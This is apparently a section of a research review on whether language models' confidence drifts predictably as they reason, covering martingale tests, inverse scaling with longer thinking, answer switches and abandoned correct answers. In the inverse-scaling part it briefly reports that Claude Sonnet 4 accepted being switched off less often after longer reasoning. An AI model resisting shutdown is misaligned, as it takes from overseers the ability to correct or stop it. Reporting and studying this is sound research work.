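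Suppose a question has two possible answers, the model gives 0.6 to one of them, and the evidence favours neither. Bayes' theorem leaves the credence at 0.6. If α is 1.163, the average that Farmer and colleagues report, the credence rises to 0.616, and if α is 0.54, it falls to 0.555. Both changes are predictable, so they violate conservation of expected evidence. For credences near 0.5 and neutral evidence, the slope in He and colleagues' regression would be about α − 1, so an α of 1.163 corresponds to a slope of about 0.16.

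The formula explained about 76% of the variation in the logarithms of the revised probabilities. On questions left out of the fitting, it cut the error by 23% compared with a simple Bayesian baseline, against 15% when α was fixed at 1. But α depended heavily on the procedure:

- It ranged from 1.05 to 1.26 across the four sets of questions in the main analysis.
- In a separate comparison of prompts, its median ranged from 0.84 down to 0.54 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.77 down to 0.66 for Claude Sonnet 4.
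- On 30 science questions, it was about 1.06 when GPT-5.2 stated its probabilities and 0.80 when the researchers read them from its token probabilities.

These results can't show whether language models generally exaggerate or underreact, because the same model has α values both above and below 1. The evidence strength b also depends on the researchers' choices, such as how sharply to convert a checker's scores into probabilities. If those choices make the evidence look stronger than it is, a coherent reasoner should discount it, and the formula will give an α below 1. One coefficient also can't separate how a model weighs the evidence from how it weighs its own first view. Farmer and colleagues present α as a description of behaviour under a given procedure, not as a test of rationality.

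They did find that reliability fell as α rose across four ways of presenting the evidence. As α went from 1.03 to 1.26, the Brier score worsened from 0.18 to 0.30. This resembles the relationship He and colleagues found in forecasting, although in the setup with the highest α, the researchers had deliberately strengthened the evidence.

Farmer and colleagues also ran the procedure for several rounds with GPT-5.2, building new evidence each time by the same method. Later rounds often had a lower α. That could be sensible if the new evidence mostly repeated the old, because a reasoner shouldn't count the same evidence twice. But a lower α also weakens the reasoner's existing credence, which it should keep.

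### Reading one's own output

Martingale tests of language models began with the simpler case of a model reading its own output. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) gives the example of a drug trial with 100 patients. The company has results for 50 of them and asks a language model to invent plausible results for the rest. The invented results contain no new information, since the model based them on the 50 real ones. If the model gives the next patient a 60% chance of recovery, its average prediction after inventing another 20 patients should still be 60%. Falck and colleagues call it "introspective hallucination" when reading its own inventions changes a model's prediction on average.

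They tested this with artificial data from known distributions, on models from Llama 2 to GPT-4. In one experiment, each model saw a sequence of 50 results, each 0 or 1, and continued it many times. They checked whether the average of the generated results stayed constant along the sequence and whether earlier generated results predicted later changes, and compared both with the range that a Bayesian reasoner would produce. Most models stayed within the range when they generated 25 results but deviated more often with 100. When the data were decimal numbers from a normal distribution, all the models except GPT-3.5 clearly failed.

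A small error rate could produce this difference between short and long sequences. If a model has an independent 1% chance of departing from coherent prediction at each invented result, it has a 22% chance of doing so at least once in 25 results and a 63% chance in 100. Falck and colleagues therefore kept most of their sequences short, since almost any model would fail a long enough test. They suggested chain-of-thought reasoning for future work, because a model that writes a trace also conditions on its own text.

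Kim and colleagues ran the test on ordinary multiple-choice questions instead of artificial data. They asked Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B to write a long list of answers to the same question, and recorded the exact probability the model gave each option before each new answer. On average, these probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. The larger OLMo-3.1-32B behaved similarly.

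The drift is a violation only if the probabilities measure the model's credence that each option is correct. Suppose a model gives option B a probability of 0.6 as its first answer and, on average, 0.4 as its fifth. If these are only probabilities of what the model will output, they are coherent, because the probability that its fifth answer would be B was 0.4 from the start. Kim and colleagues' prompt encourages reading them as credences, because it tells the model to sample every answer independently from the probabilities it gives the options. But the drift could also mean that the model is bad at following this unusual instruction.

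Kim and colleagues' accuracy results make it hard to accept their suggestion that the probabilities, once they stop drifting, are the model's true credences. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday knowledge questions, Llama was right 78% of the time when asked directly but only 50% of the time when they took its answer from the long list. Answers from the list were also less accurate on the other two question sets.

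Kim and colleagues fixed most of this by adding "seed answers". They asked the question several times in separate conversations and put the answers into the prompt before the model began its list. With five seed answers, Llama's drift shrank and its accuracy on CommonsenseQA returned to 78%. The seeds indicate how often the model gives each answer when asked normally, so it doesn't have to estimate these frequencies from its own list.

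Kim and colleagues also greatly reduced the drift in both models by training them with a penalty called the self-consistency loss. The loss compares a model's average probabilities for one answer in the list with its average probabilities for a later answer, up to six answers ahead. It treats the later probabilities as the target and adjusts the model so that the earlier ones match. They prove that if the probabilities at all these distances are close enough, the sequence is approximately a martingale.

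Better coherence didn't always improve calibration. On CommonsenseQA, the gap between Llama's confidence and its accuracy was 0.067 with the training and five seed answers, compared with 0.107 when asked directly. On a set of academic questions, OLMo's gap was 0.299 with the training and seeds, but 0.094 without either. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a model can be coherent and still badly calibrated.

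This limits the use of such a loss on chains of thought. The loss moves early probabilities toward the average of later ones, which helps only if the later ones are more accurate. If long reasoning makes a model overconfident, the training would make it overconfident sooner. Using the loss in the forecasting setups where He and colleagues found Brier scores above 0.25 could remove the drift but make the early forecasts worse.

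As a first step toward studying reasoning traces, Kim and colleagues asked OLMo-3.1-32B to write a series of complete solutions to each of 50 school mathematics problems and 50 graduate science questions. They converted each solution into a list of numbers representing its content, averaged the lists at each position in the series over many runs, and compared each average with the one five positions later. The similarity was low at first and then rose, and seed solutions made it rise sooner.

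This measures whether the solutions resemble each other, not how probable the model considers an answer. Two correct solutions can differ in method and wording, and the prompt forbade the model from writing "same solution" in place of a new one. The experiment also compares finished solutions, so it doesn't show what happens to a credence within a single trace.

### Fixed mathematical claims

A literature search found no martingale test that follows a model's credence in a fixed mathematical or logical claim while it reasons. He and colleagues tested three domains, none of them mathematical. Farmer and colleagues included TheoremQA, a set of questions that require applying theorems, and found an α of 1.12, but they measured the response to evidence they supplied. Zhou and colleagues used competition mathematics, but they tracked the chance that the model's current answer was correct, which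 can drift even in a coherent reasoner.

Mathematical claims would make a better test of drift than forecasts or opinions. Experimenters can determine exactly which claims are true, so they can check whether early or late credences are miscalibrated. Chance events can't affect the results, as they can when a well-judged forecast of 0.8 fails. Experimenters can also generate many claims easily. For example, they could pick numbers near one million that have no prime factor below 100, about 60% of which are prime, and track the model's credence that each one is prime as it reasons.

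The slopes are small, so detecting them takes many claims. If credences before a step have a standard deviation of 0.2 and typically change by 0.1, detecting a slope of 0.037 at the usual significance level takes about 730 independent claims.

Even with enough claims, a slope of zero would be hard to interpret, because a model could overrate long proofs and underrate short ones by the same amount. The experimenter would need a separate regression for each kind of problem to detect this.

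## Experiments that vary how long a model thinks

Regression tests require measuring the model's credence, and every way of measuring it has its own errors. Another kind of experiment varies how long a model thinks about the same questions and counts its correct answers, which requires only an answer key. More thinking doesn't make a coherent, calibrated reasoner's best guesses less accurate on average, so if accuracy falls, either the model or the comparison has a fault.

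### Tasks that punish long thinking

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, built tasks on which accuracy falls as reasoning grows longer, a pattern they call inverse scaling. They tested nine models: Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 from Anthropic, o3-mini, o4-mini and o3 from OpenAI, and the openly available Qwen3-32B, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. There were five main tasks:

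- Misleading Math asks a trivial counting question, such as how many fruits you have if you have an apple and an orange, with one to five irrelevant mathematical statements in between. The answer is always 2.
- Misleading Python does the same with irrelevant snippets of code.
- Famous Paradoxes words a trivial question like a well-known puzzle. One version gives the odds that two people in a room share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are.
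- Grades Regression asks for a student's grade, from 0 to 10, given facts such as hours of study, hours of sleep and stress level. The prompt contains either no examples of other students or 8 or 16 of them.
- Zebra Puzzles are logic puzzles in which the model must work out from a list of clues who has which property.

In the controlled setting, the prompt gave the Claude and open models a token budget and told them to use all of it, while the OpenAI models ran at low, medium or high effort. In the natural setting, the prompt mentioned no budget. The researchers took five answers to each question, ranked them from shortest to longest, and compared the accuracy of all the shortest answers, all the second shortest, and so on.

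| Task | Controlled setting | Natural setting |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading Math | All Claude models fell, Opus 4 from nearly 100% to 85–90%; the others mostly held steady or rose | Claude and open models fell, DeepSeek-R1 from 70% to 30% with five distractors |
| Misleading Python | All Claude models fell, Opus 4 to about 80%; the OpenAI models rose | Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 fell; most others changed little |
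| Famous Paradoxes | Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1 fell | Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1 fell; o3 held steady |
| Grades, no examples | Sonnet 3.7, Opus 4, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 got worse; Qwen3-32B improved | Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini got worse; most others were flat or noisy |
| Zebra Puzzles | Claude models and o3-mini mostly rose; the others were noisy or flat | All nine models fell |

For DeepSeek-R1 on the controlled Zebra Puzzles, the paper's main text describes a pronounced fall, but its appendix describes a flat or noisy trend. The table follows the appendix.

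Gema and colleagues name five types of failure in longer reasoning. Claude models became more distracted by irrelevant information. OpenAI's models resisted distraction, but when a question's wording resembled a famous puzzle, they applied that puzzle's solution. On Famous Paradoxes, o3 did better when extra distractors made the puzzle harder to recognize. In the grades task, models first made the sensible assumption that study hours matter most, then shifted to features that matter less. In the Zebra Puzzles, models lost focus, testing one hypothesis after another and doubting their own deductions. Finally, longer reasoning sometimes strengthened worrying statements. When asked about being switched off, Claude Sonnet 4 accepted it in 60% of answers after little reasoning and 47% after much more, though o3 moved slightly the other way and there was no clear trend on most of the paper's other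 safety questions.

These tasks were designed to be unusual. On four sets of ordinary arithmetic word problems, the three models tested, Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3, did not become less accurate with longer reasoning. One of the sets contained irrelevant details, though easier ones than those in Misleading Math. Distractors from unrelated fields, such as remarks about philosophy, lowered accuracy by at most about two percentage points. The models' reasoning on the ordinary problems stayed under 1,000 tokens, so accuracy could still decline at greater lengths.

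### Budgets on competition mathematics

Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, looked for a decline in accuracy on standard tests. They ran two openly available 32-billion-parameter models, DeepSeek-R1-32B and s1-32B, at 32 reasoning budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens. When a model tried to stop early, they added "Wait" to make it continue, and when it reached the budget, they made it answer. This table gives accuracy, in percent, on the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025.

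| Budget (tokens) | 500 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 | 8,000 | 12,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-32B | 28.2 | 37.8 | 46.5 | 50.2 | 53.8 | 55.8 | 54.9 |
| s1-32B | 24.8 | 33.2 | 41.8 | 44.5 | 47.1 | 47.6 | 45.8 |

The gain per extra token shrinks steadily, and both curves dip at the end. On 198 graduate-level science questions, R1-32B peaked at 55.6% with 10,000 tokens and fell to 53.1% with 16,000, a loss of about five questions. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems graded by difficulty, the best token budget rose from 1,000 for the easiest level to 7,500 for the hardest.

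The late dip on AIME is weak evidence that accuracy falls after 12,000 tokens. One problem in 60 is worth 1.7 percentage points, so R1-32B's fall of 0.9 points amounts to about half a problem, which a single deterministic run on each problem can't produce. The paper also lists 24 changes from wrong to right and 79 from right to wrong after that mark, a net loss of 55 right answers, but the model had only about 33 to lose. The flattening of the curves is much larger than these discrepancies.

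Adding "Wait" also changes what the experiment measures, because the model isn't allowed to stop. Zhou, Ling and colleagues therefore let R1-32B decide when to stop on the mathematics problems. Its accuracy was 71.9% on traces shorter than 4,000 tokens and 44.7% on those longer than 12,000. But as they note, the model tends to write longer traces for harder problems. The two hardest levels produced 78% of the traces longer than 8,000 tokens, so this comparison can't show that the additional reasoning lowered accuracy.

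### Which traces are still running

The same problem affects many published curves of accuracy against length. An experimenter lets a model think, forces an answer every few hundred tokens, and averages over the traces still running at each point. Traces on easy problems tend to end early and correctly, so those left at 4,000 tokens are mostly attempts at harder problems. Their average accuracy can be lower than the average at 2,000 tokens even if no answer got worse.

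Zhou, Rong and Lin give an exact identity that separates the two effects. Let A(T) be 1 if an answer forced after T tokens would be right and 0 otherwise, and let τ be the length at which the trace ends. The usual curve is M(T) = E[A(T) | τ ≥ T], the accuracy among traces that reach T. For a later point T′,

M(T′) − M(T) = E[A(T′) − A(T) | τ ≥ T′] + (E[A(T) | τ ≥ T′] − E[A(T) | τ ≥ T]).

The first term on the right measures how much answers improved between T and T′ among the traces that reach T′. The bracketed term uses only the answers at T. It compares the traces that will reach T′ with all those that reached T, so it measures how much the group has changed. The identity holds because E[A(T) | τ ≥ T′] appears once with each sign and cancels.

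Suppose 100 traces reach 2,000 tokens, and forced answers at that point are right in 60 of them. Before 4,000 tokens, 40 of the traces finish, 36 of which already had the right answer at 2,000. Of the 60 that continue, 24 (40%) had the right answer at 2,000 tokens and 30 (50%) have it at 4,000.

- The curve falls from 60% to 50%.
- The change within traces is 50 − 40 = +10 points.
- The change in composition is 40 − 60 = −20 points.

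Over all 100 traces, the number of right answers rose from 60 to 66. Stopping at 2,000 tokens would have meant six fewer right answers, though someone who saw only the curve would conclude that the model should have stopped there.

Zhou, Rong and Lin applied the identity to six small reasoning models on MATH-500. They added up the changes over four 512-token steps, from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens. The figures are in percentage points.

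| Model | Change in the curve | Within traces | Composition |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | −8.3 | +8.5 | −16.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | −4.4 | +20.0 | −24.4 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | −2.6 | +7.6 | −10.2 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | −9.3 | +16.6 | −25.9 |
| Phi-4-mini 3.8B | −7.5 | +9.1 | −16.6 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | +7.1 | +8.7 | −1.7 |

Five of the six curves fell, but in all six models the traces that kept running improved on average. The curve for Qwen3.5 2B rose, and its mix of traces still running hardly changed. On OlympiadBench, a harder set of problems, the curve for the 1.5-billion-parameter model also fell, by 4.4 points, because an 11.7-point loss from the changing mix outweighed a 7.3-point gain within traces.

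Each of these totals adds up steps measured on a shrinking group of traces, so it isn't the improvement of any single set of traces. For the 1.5B model, 222 traces reached the end of the first step and 151 reached the end of the last. Those 151 changed by −0.7 points in the last step (95% confidence interval −4.0 to +2.6), so the improvement had stopped by then. With a cap of 16,384 tokens, the curve fell by 28.6 points between 4,096 tokens and the cap, with +7.9 points from changes within traces and −36.5 from composition. The interval for the change within traces runs from −4.4 to +21.8, which is consistent with a small real decline at long budgets, but not with one close to the fall in the curve.

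A token cap creates a similar illusion when experimenters sort traces by length after generating them. The 1.5B model's accuracy fell 9.1 points for every additional 512 tokens across all traces, but only 2.4 points among traces that ended before the cap. The drop was larger in the full set because its longest group consisted largely of traces that the cap had cut off before the model reached an answer. The 2.4-point estimate still pools easy and hard problems.

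Early stopping could have improved accuracy only slightly in these experiments. Stopping every trace at its best point, which requires knowing the right answers, would have added 1.8 points for the 1.5B model and 2.5 for the 7B model. None of the 44 practical rules that Zhou, Rong and Lin tried on the 1.5B model improved accuracy while using fewer tokens. The models sometimes abandoned a correct answer as they kept thinking, but they corrected wrong answers more often.

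All six models have at most 8 billion parameters, and the problems were ordinary mathematics without traps. On AIME 2024, where the 1.5B model was right only 17.5% of the time, accuracy rose among the traces that reached the 4,096-token cap, but few traces ever had a correct answer to lose. The decomposition therefore explains why many curves fall, but it does not show that every reported fall has this cause.

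### Which declines survive the objection

In their controlled setting, Gema and colleagues test every question at every reasoning budget. A changing mix of questions therefore cannot explain the declines of the Claude models on Misleading Math and Misleading Python, of Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1 on Famous Paradoxes, or of several models on the grades task without examples.

The instruction to use up every token could push a model into padding, which might itself hurt performance. Gema and colleagues also ran a version in which the prompt said the model didn't need to use its whole budget. The Claude models' performance still fell on Misleading Math, but Opus 4's performance on Misleading Python fell less than it had under the original instruction. The instruction may therefore explain part of the damage on some tasks, but not all of it.

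The natural setting is harder to interpret. Ranking five answers to the same question by length removes differences between questions, but the answers still differ in how well the reasoning is going. Suppose a model makes an early mistake in two of its five attempts at a Zebra Puzzle. In both, it runs into contradictions and keeps searching, and it recovers in one. The long attempts are right half the time and the short ones nearly always, but the mistake caused the extra length, and the extra thinking rescued an answer. Gema and colleagues found this pattern in the traces, where the longest ones often contained repeated attempts to resolve contradictions.

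The Zebra Puzzles probably show this effect. All nine models were less accurate in their longer natural answers, yet most of them became more accurate or showed no clear trend when the prompt asked for more thinking. DeepSeek-R1's drop in accuracy from 70% to 30% on Misleading Math also appeared only in the natural setting. These results show that answers with long traces are less likely to be correct, but they don't show that stopping sooner would have helped.

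Zhou, Ling and colleagues ran every AIME problem at every budget, so a changing mix of problems can't explain the dip they report, though the doubts about its size remain. Fan, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs*, report that longer reasoning makes many models worse at answering questions about sound, and they attribute this to training that rewards only the final answer. They define performance at a length limit L as accuracy over traces no longer than L. As written, this measure adds longer traces as the limit rises, so the average could fall because harder questions enter it, even if no answer got worse. Their comparison of audio models with and without reasoning doesn't depend on this definition.

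### Frontier models at different effort settings

Developers of the largest models now let users choose an effort setting, from low to extra-high or "max", which changes how much the model thinks without setting a fixed number of tokens. Several 2026 benchmarks ran the same questions at more than one setting, so different questions can't explain the differences in results. In most of these benchmarks, models did better at higher settings, though some gains were small.

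In *Mine Odyssey* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning in AI agents, Claude Opus 5 completed 35.0% of 180 tasks at low effort and 50.6% at max effort, which used 3.4 times as many tokens. On *Argo-Bench* (2026), which tests the kind of data work large companies do, the GPT-6 and Claude models improved with each increase in effort. On *SciResearch-Eval* (2026), a test of scientific judgment, the ranges Claude Opus 5.5 gave for unknown quantities contained the true value 62% of the time at default effort and 97% at extra-high.

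In two other studies, effort made almost no difference. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) asked models which meaning a word had in a sentence. GPT-5.5 scored 95.0% at low effort and 95.6% at extra-high, while Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 92.2% to 91.8%. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), a visual test with 85 items, spending 31 times as much per item on Claude Fable 5 did not improve its score. The models seemed not to get the right information from the image, which more reasoning doesn't fix.

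The clearest fall in accuracy comes from *CaveBench* (2026), which asks models to work out physical mechanisms from images. On the same 200 questions, OpenAI's Sol rose from 59.5% at low effort to 74.0% at high, while Google's Gemini fell from 15.5% (31 right answers) to 8.0% (16). Even if Gemini got no question right at both effort levels, chance would produce a gap that large only about 4% of the time. *CaveBench* suggests that more effort draws attention to more details of an image, which the model may then misread and build on. Because *CaveBench* tested only two models, Gemini's fall is worth following up but doesn't establish a general tendency.

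Other drops are smaller or have an ordinary explanation. On Argo-Bench, Qwen 3.8 Max scored 26.3 at medium effort and 24.4 at high, but it was the only model to run out of space in its context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. Long reasoning fills this window sooner, so the drop may not reflect the quality of the reasoning. Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 26.9 to 26.2 on the same benchmark. In the earlier *FrontierCS* (2025), GPT-5 Thinking's score on open-ended algorithm problems fell from 15.3 at medium effort to 12.6 at high.

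Task-by-task comparisons can make random variation look like harm from extra effort. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) tested eight models on Terminal-Bench, which has 89 tasks that agents carry out on the command line. Every model failed some tasks at its highest effort that it had solved at its lowest. When GPT-5.6 Sol moved from high to extra-high effort, it lost eight tasks and gained five. If each of the 13 changes were equally likely to be a loss or a gain, a split at least this uneven would occur 58% of the time. The study does not claim to have established that these losses reflect a lower chance of success.

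*CLASHarness* (2026), which evaluates agents that must share a computer with others, reports such a test for each model. From low to high effort, Claude Sonnet 5 gained 53 tasks and lost 11, which can't plausibly be chance. Claude Opus 5 gained 33 and lost 23, which could be chance. A model can therefore fail many tasks at higher effort that it solved at lower effort, while its overall chance of success stays the same or rises.

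So inverse scaling appears in today's largest models for some combinations of model and task. None of these 2026 benchmarks included the tasks that Gema and colleagues designed to mislead models, so they can't show whether newer Claude models still miscount an apple and an orange.

### From falling accuracy to drifting credence

A surviving decline in accuracy shows that longer thinking made a model's answers worse, but it doesn't by itself show that the model's credences drifted. For example, two quite different models could both give the right answer, 2, to 98% of counting questions without thinking and to 85% after long thought.

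The first starts with a credence of 0.98 in "the answer is 2" and ends with an average credence of 0.85. This predictable drop of 0.13 violates conservation of expected evidence.

The second model starts with a credence of 0.85 that the answer is 2, and suspects that the question may be a trick. It still answers 2 almost every time, since that is its best guess. After long thought, it becomes certain of 2 in 85% of traces and certain of another answer in the rest, so its average credence is still 0.85. This model reasons badly, because long thought sometimes leads it to false beliefs, and its early credence was too low for claims that are nearly always true. But its early credence already reflected the chance that it would change its mind, so its credences didn't drift predictably.

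Accuracy alone can't separate the two models, but the first credence together with the share of abandoned answers sometimes can. Suppose a model always gives its most probable answer, and abandons its first answer in a share f of traces. When it abandons an answer, some other answer has become at least as probable, so its credence in the first can be at most 0.5. In the other traces, it can be at most 1. If its credences are conserved, then

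initial credence in the first answer ≤ 1 − f/2, on average.

A model that changes 15% of its answers follows the rule only if its average credence in its original answers was at most 0.925. If that average was 0.98, the model violated the rule, and the experimenter can tell this without measuring its credence again.

Claude Opus 4's accuracy on Misleading Math fell from nearly 100% to 85–90%, so it gave up the answer 2 in at least a tenth of cases. To fit the rule, its average initial credence in 2 would have to be 0.95 or less. Gema and colleagues report accuracy and not the model's probabilities, but they sampled the Claude models' answers at a temperature of 1, so the model gives each answer about as often as the probability it assigns to it. A model that says 2 nearly every time without thinking therefore gives 2 an average probability near 1, and after long thought this average is 0.85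 to 0.90. If those probabilities are read as credences, the decline is clearly drift. A credence near 1 also has almost no room to rise, so gains on other questions that look the same to the model couldn't balance the loss.

As with Kim and colleagues' lists of answers, though, the probability that a model gives an answer may not be its credence in that answer. Training can make a model give its best guess almost every time even when it is unsure. To settle this, one could ask the model, before and after reasoning, for the probability that the answer is 2, and compare the averages over the same questions.

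The grades task may come closer to showing drift, although it involves no probabilities. A predicted grade estimates a fixed quantity, and the rule applies to estimates as it does to credences. With more reasoning, Claude Opus 4's predictions followed study hours less closely and followed sleep and stress more. If this reflects a change in how the model weighs these factors, anyone who knows about the change can forecast that a student who studies a lot but sleeps badly will get a lower prediction after long thought than after short thought, because those facts are in the prompt from the start. The published correlations suggest such a shift but don't give its size, since a weaker correlation with study hours could also come from noisier predictions.

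Experimenters who compare credences at different budgets must also avoid averaging over only the traces still running. Zhou, Rong and Lin prove that if a quantity like this is conserved, its average at the moment of stopping equals its starting value for any limited budget, even if the model decides when to stop, as long as that decision uses only what it has written so far. Suppose the reasoner in the prime number example stops if the hurried test passes and continues if it fails. Half the time it stops with a credence of 0.9, and half the time it continues with a credence of 0.3. The average over all traces is still 0.6, but a graph of only the traces still running would show credence falling from 0.6 to 0.3, even though the reasoner made no error.

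## Answer switches and abandoned solutions inside traces

Comparing final answers at a few reasoning budgets can miss changes in between. A model may find the right answer, drop it and find it again. To detect such changes, researchers force an answer at many points along one trace and record the sequence, which shows when the answer last changed and whether the model ever moved away from a correct one.

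### Recording an answer after every sentence

In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) cut each trace after every sentence, closed the reasoning block and added the opening words of an answer for the model to complete. They also forced an answer before any reasoning, so a trace of 50 sentences gives 51 answers. A switch is a change between consecutive answers, and the model has settled once it has made its last switch.

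The experiments tested four Qwen3 models and GPT-OSS-20B on answering multiple-choice questions, solving mathematics problems with numerical answers, writing a search query, and choosing a tool from a list. These are the results for the smallest model, Qwen3-4B.

| Task | Traces with no switch | Switches per trace | Switches per trace after filtering out brief flips | Share of tokens after the last switch |
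|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 58.6% | 3.59 | 0.61 | 35.7% |
| Numerical answer | 19.4% | 7.15 | 1.64 | 42.6% |
| Search query | 53.5% | 0.85 | 0.41 | 64.7% |
| Tool selection | 97.7% | 0.21 | 0.02 | 41.3% |

Datta and colleagues report that the answer changed in 32% of queries overall, but this average depends heavily on the mix of tasks. The answer changed in about 2% of tool selections and 81% of numerical problems.

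Many switches are brief flips, in which the model leaves an answer and returns to it within three sentences. Datta and colleagues treat these as noise and filter them out by accepting a new answer only once it has lasted for several consecutive sentences. For multiple-choice and numerical questions, they recorded the model's most probable answer instead of a random sample, so chance in the sampling can't explain the flips. The flips could occur when two answers have nearly equal probabilities, since a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 can change which one is more probable. The sequence of answers also misses large changes in probability that leave the same answer on top, such as a rise from 0.55 to 0.99.

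Because the sequence of answers doesn't record how far a credence moved, it can't show whether a model that switches often is incoherent. At high effort, GPT-OSS-20B averaged 13 switches per trace on numerical problems. For a coherent reasoner, the squared changes in its credence in a fixed answer can't sum to more than 0.25 on average. If all 13 switches were between the same two answers, the swings could average no more than about 0.14, for example from 0.43 to 0.57. Larger average swings would exceed this limit but could produce the same sequence of answers.

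### When answers settle

After its last switch, Qwen3-4B wrote another 760 tokens on average. On harder questions, from GPQA-Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions), AIME 2026 and the expert-level Humanity's Last Exam, 32% to 67% of the reasoning came after the last switch. These shares seem to exclude traces with no switch. Nearly 98% of Qwen3-4B's tool selections never changed, so including those traces would put almost all the tokens after the model settled on an answer, but the published share for tool selection is 41%. If traces with no switch were as long as the others, including them would raise the multiple-choice share from 36% to about 73%.

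Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026), in *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, found that five reasoning models wrote 41–52% of their reasoning tokens after first reaching their final answer. Counting from the last answer switch would start later in some traces. A model that moves from 18 to 12 and back to 18 reaches its final answer at the first 18 but settles on it only at the second.

The point at which a model appears to settle on an answer also depends on how much it may write when forced to answer. Wei, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Spinning Wheels*, stopped traces at many lengths and measured the accuracy and length of the response that followed. When they stopped the reasoning partway, the model often wrote a longer response and did some of the missing work there. With longer reasoning, responses became short and accuracy reached a high plateau. A forced answer with room for explanation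 can therefore reflect reasoning done after the trace was stopped, which makes the model appear to settle too early. Datta and colleagues avoid most of this problem in their multiple-choice and numerical tasks by reading the most probable answer immediately.

Wei and colleagues call the start of the last stage the reasoning completion point. For DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B on AIME 2024, they marked by hand where the model first gave a definite answer. This point varied widely between problems and models, with no clear pattern, so no fixed budget would match it. As a trace nears completion, the marker that ends the model's thinking rises in the ranking of probable next tokens. Stopping when it ranked high enough cut token use by over 30% on average without lowering accuracy.

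It is easy to identify afterwards when a model settled on its answer, but hard to tell while it is still reasoning. Min and colleagues tested an existing rule that stops the model once consecutive forced answers agree. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, it saved 91% of tokens, but accuracy fell from 81.7% to 23.2%. Their own method waits until a reasoning step mostly repeats the one before it, then checks that the forced answer is stable and that the model is confident in it. It saved 26% of tokens on average with no loss of accuracy, whereas 41–52% of tokens came after the models first reached their final answers.

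Reasoning after the last switch isn't necessarily wasted either. In Corfield's truncated-cone example, checking the formula raised credence in it without changing which formula was favoured, and nobody knew beforehand that it would pass. When the answer doesn't change, the later reasoning may only explain a decision already made, as the title of Datta and colleagues' paper suggests, or it may be a useful check that the answer passed.

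### Correct answers that models abandon

In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) made the model answer after every line of a trace and looked for cases where it gave the right answer at some point but ended on a wrong one. They call this harmful overthinking. The figures below are percentages of questions.

| Model and test | Right at the end | Right at some point | Right, then lost |
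|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 55.8 | 77.9 | 22.1 |
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 58.3 | 91.7 | 33.3 |
| InternS1, GPQA | 64.4 | 84.7 | 20.3 |
| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 38.9 | 72.2 | 33.3 |

For five models that reason about images, stopping at the first correct answer would have added nearly 10 points on average.

A single correct forced answer counts as "right at some point", which can happen by luck on a four-option question. A model that guessed afresh at only five points would pick the right option at least once 76% of the time, and Qwen3's GPQA traces averaged 125 steps. Caldarella and colleagues argue against this explanation because models lost correct answers more often on open-ended questions, where lucky guesses are rarer, than on multiple-choice ones (24% against 11% of the questions solved at some point). But the two groups contain different questions, and differences in difficulty or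 trace length might explain the gap. The AIME figures are harder to explain by luck, since the answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, although the test has only 30 problems.

They also report that the probability of a model still being correct falls to about 0.2 roughly 100 steps after its first correct answer. The image models' traces averaged 17 steps, so only unusually long traces contribute to that figure, and those tend to come from harder questions.

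When Zhou, Ling and colleagues examined by hand 80 cases in which R1-32B lost a correct answer on AIME, they sorted them into three groups:

- In 54 cases (67.5%), the model explicitly reconsidered the correct answer and rejected it.
- In 16 (20%), it tried another method and made a mistake in carrying it out.
- In 10 (12.5%), they attributed the loss to degraded output.

Words of hesitation seem to cause some of these losses. In *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026) studied quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision to save memory. They used GPT-5 to sort a 1.5-billion-parameter model's errors on MATH-500, after tuning GPT-5's instructions until it agreed with human sorting over 95% of the time. The model had reached the correct solution in 19 of its 72 errors (26%) at full precision and in 139 of 265 (52%)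 with 3-bit weights.

The full-precision and 3-bit models disagreed most on words such as "wait", "but" and "alternatively", and these words were more likely where the full-precision model's next-word prediction was already uncertain. Lotfi and colleagues then lowered the probability of 50 such words. Traces became 12–23% shorter on average, accuracy stayed the same or improved, and losses of correct answers fell by up to 58%. Lowering the probability of 50 random tokens had no consistent effect.

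### Leaving a promising line too early

A model can also abandon a good approach before reaching an answer with it. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, call this underthinking. They split traces from QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1 wherever the model changed its approach. On AIME 2024, wrong responses contained on average 225% more tokens and 418% more changes of approach than right ones.

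Harder problems could produce both more changes of approach and more errors, so Wang and colleagues tested whether the abandoned approaches could have worked. They gave two other reasoning models the correct answer and had them rate their confidence that each approach would lead to it. If either model gave the top rating, they counted the approach as correct. Over 70% of wrong responses contained at least one correct approach by this measure, often among the first few.

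This test is too inaccurate to support the 70% figure. In a check on 90 approaches with known outcomes, it passed about 18% of the wrong ones. If every wrong approach had an independent 18% chance of passing, a response with six wrong approaches would have about a 70% chance of containing at least one that passed. One of the traces Wang and colleagues show has 25 approaches.

Their intervention gives better evidence. They lowered the probability of words that begin a new approach, and QwQ-32B-Preview's accuracy improved on all three test sets without further training, so at least some changes of approach were harmful. But the improvement doesn't measure drift, because a model might leave a correct approach while its credence in the correct answer is still low.

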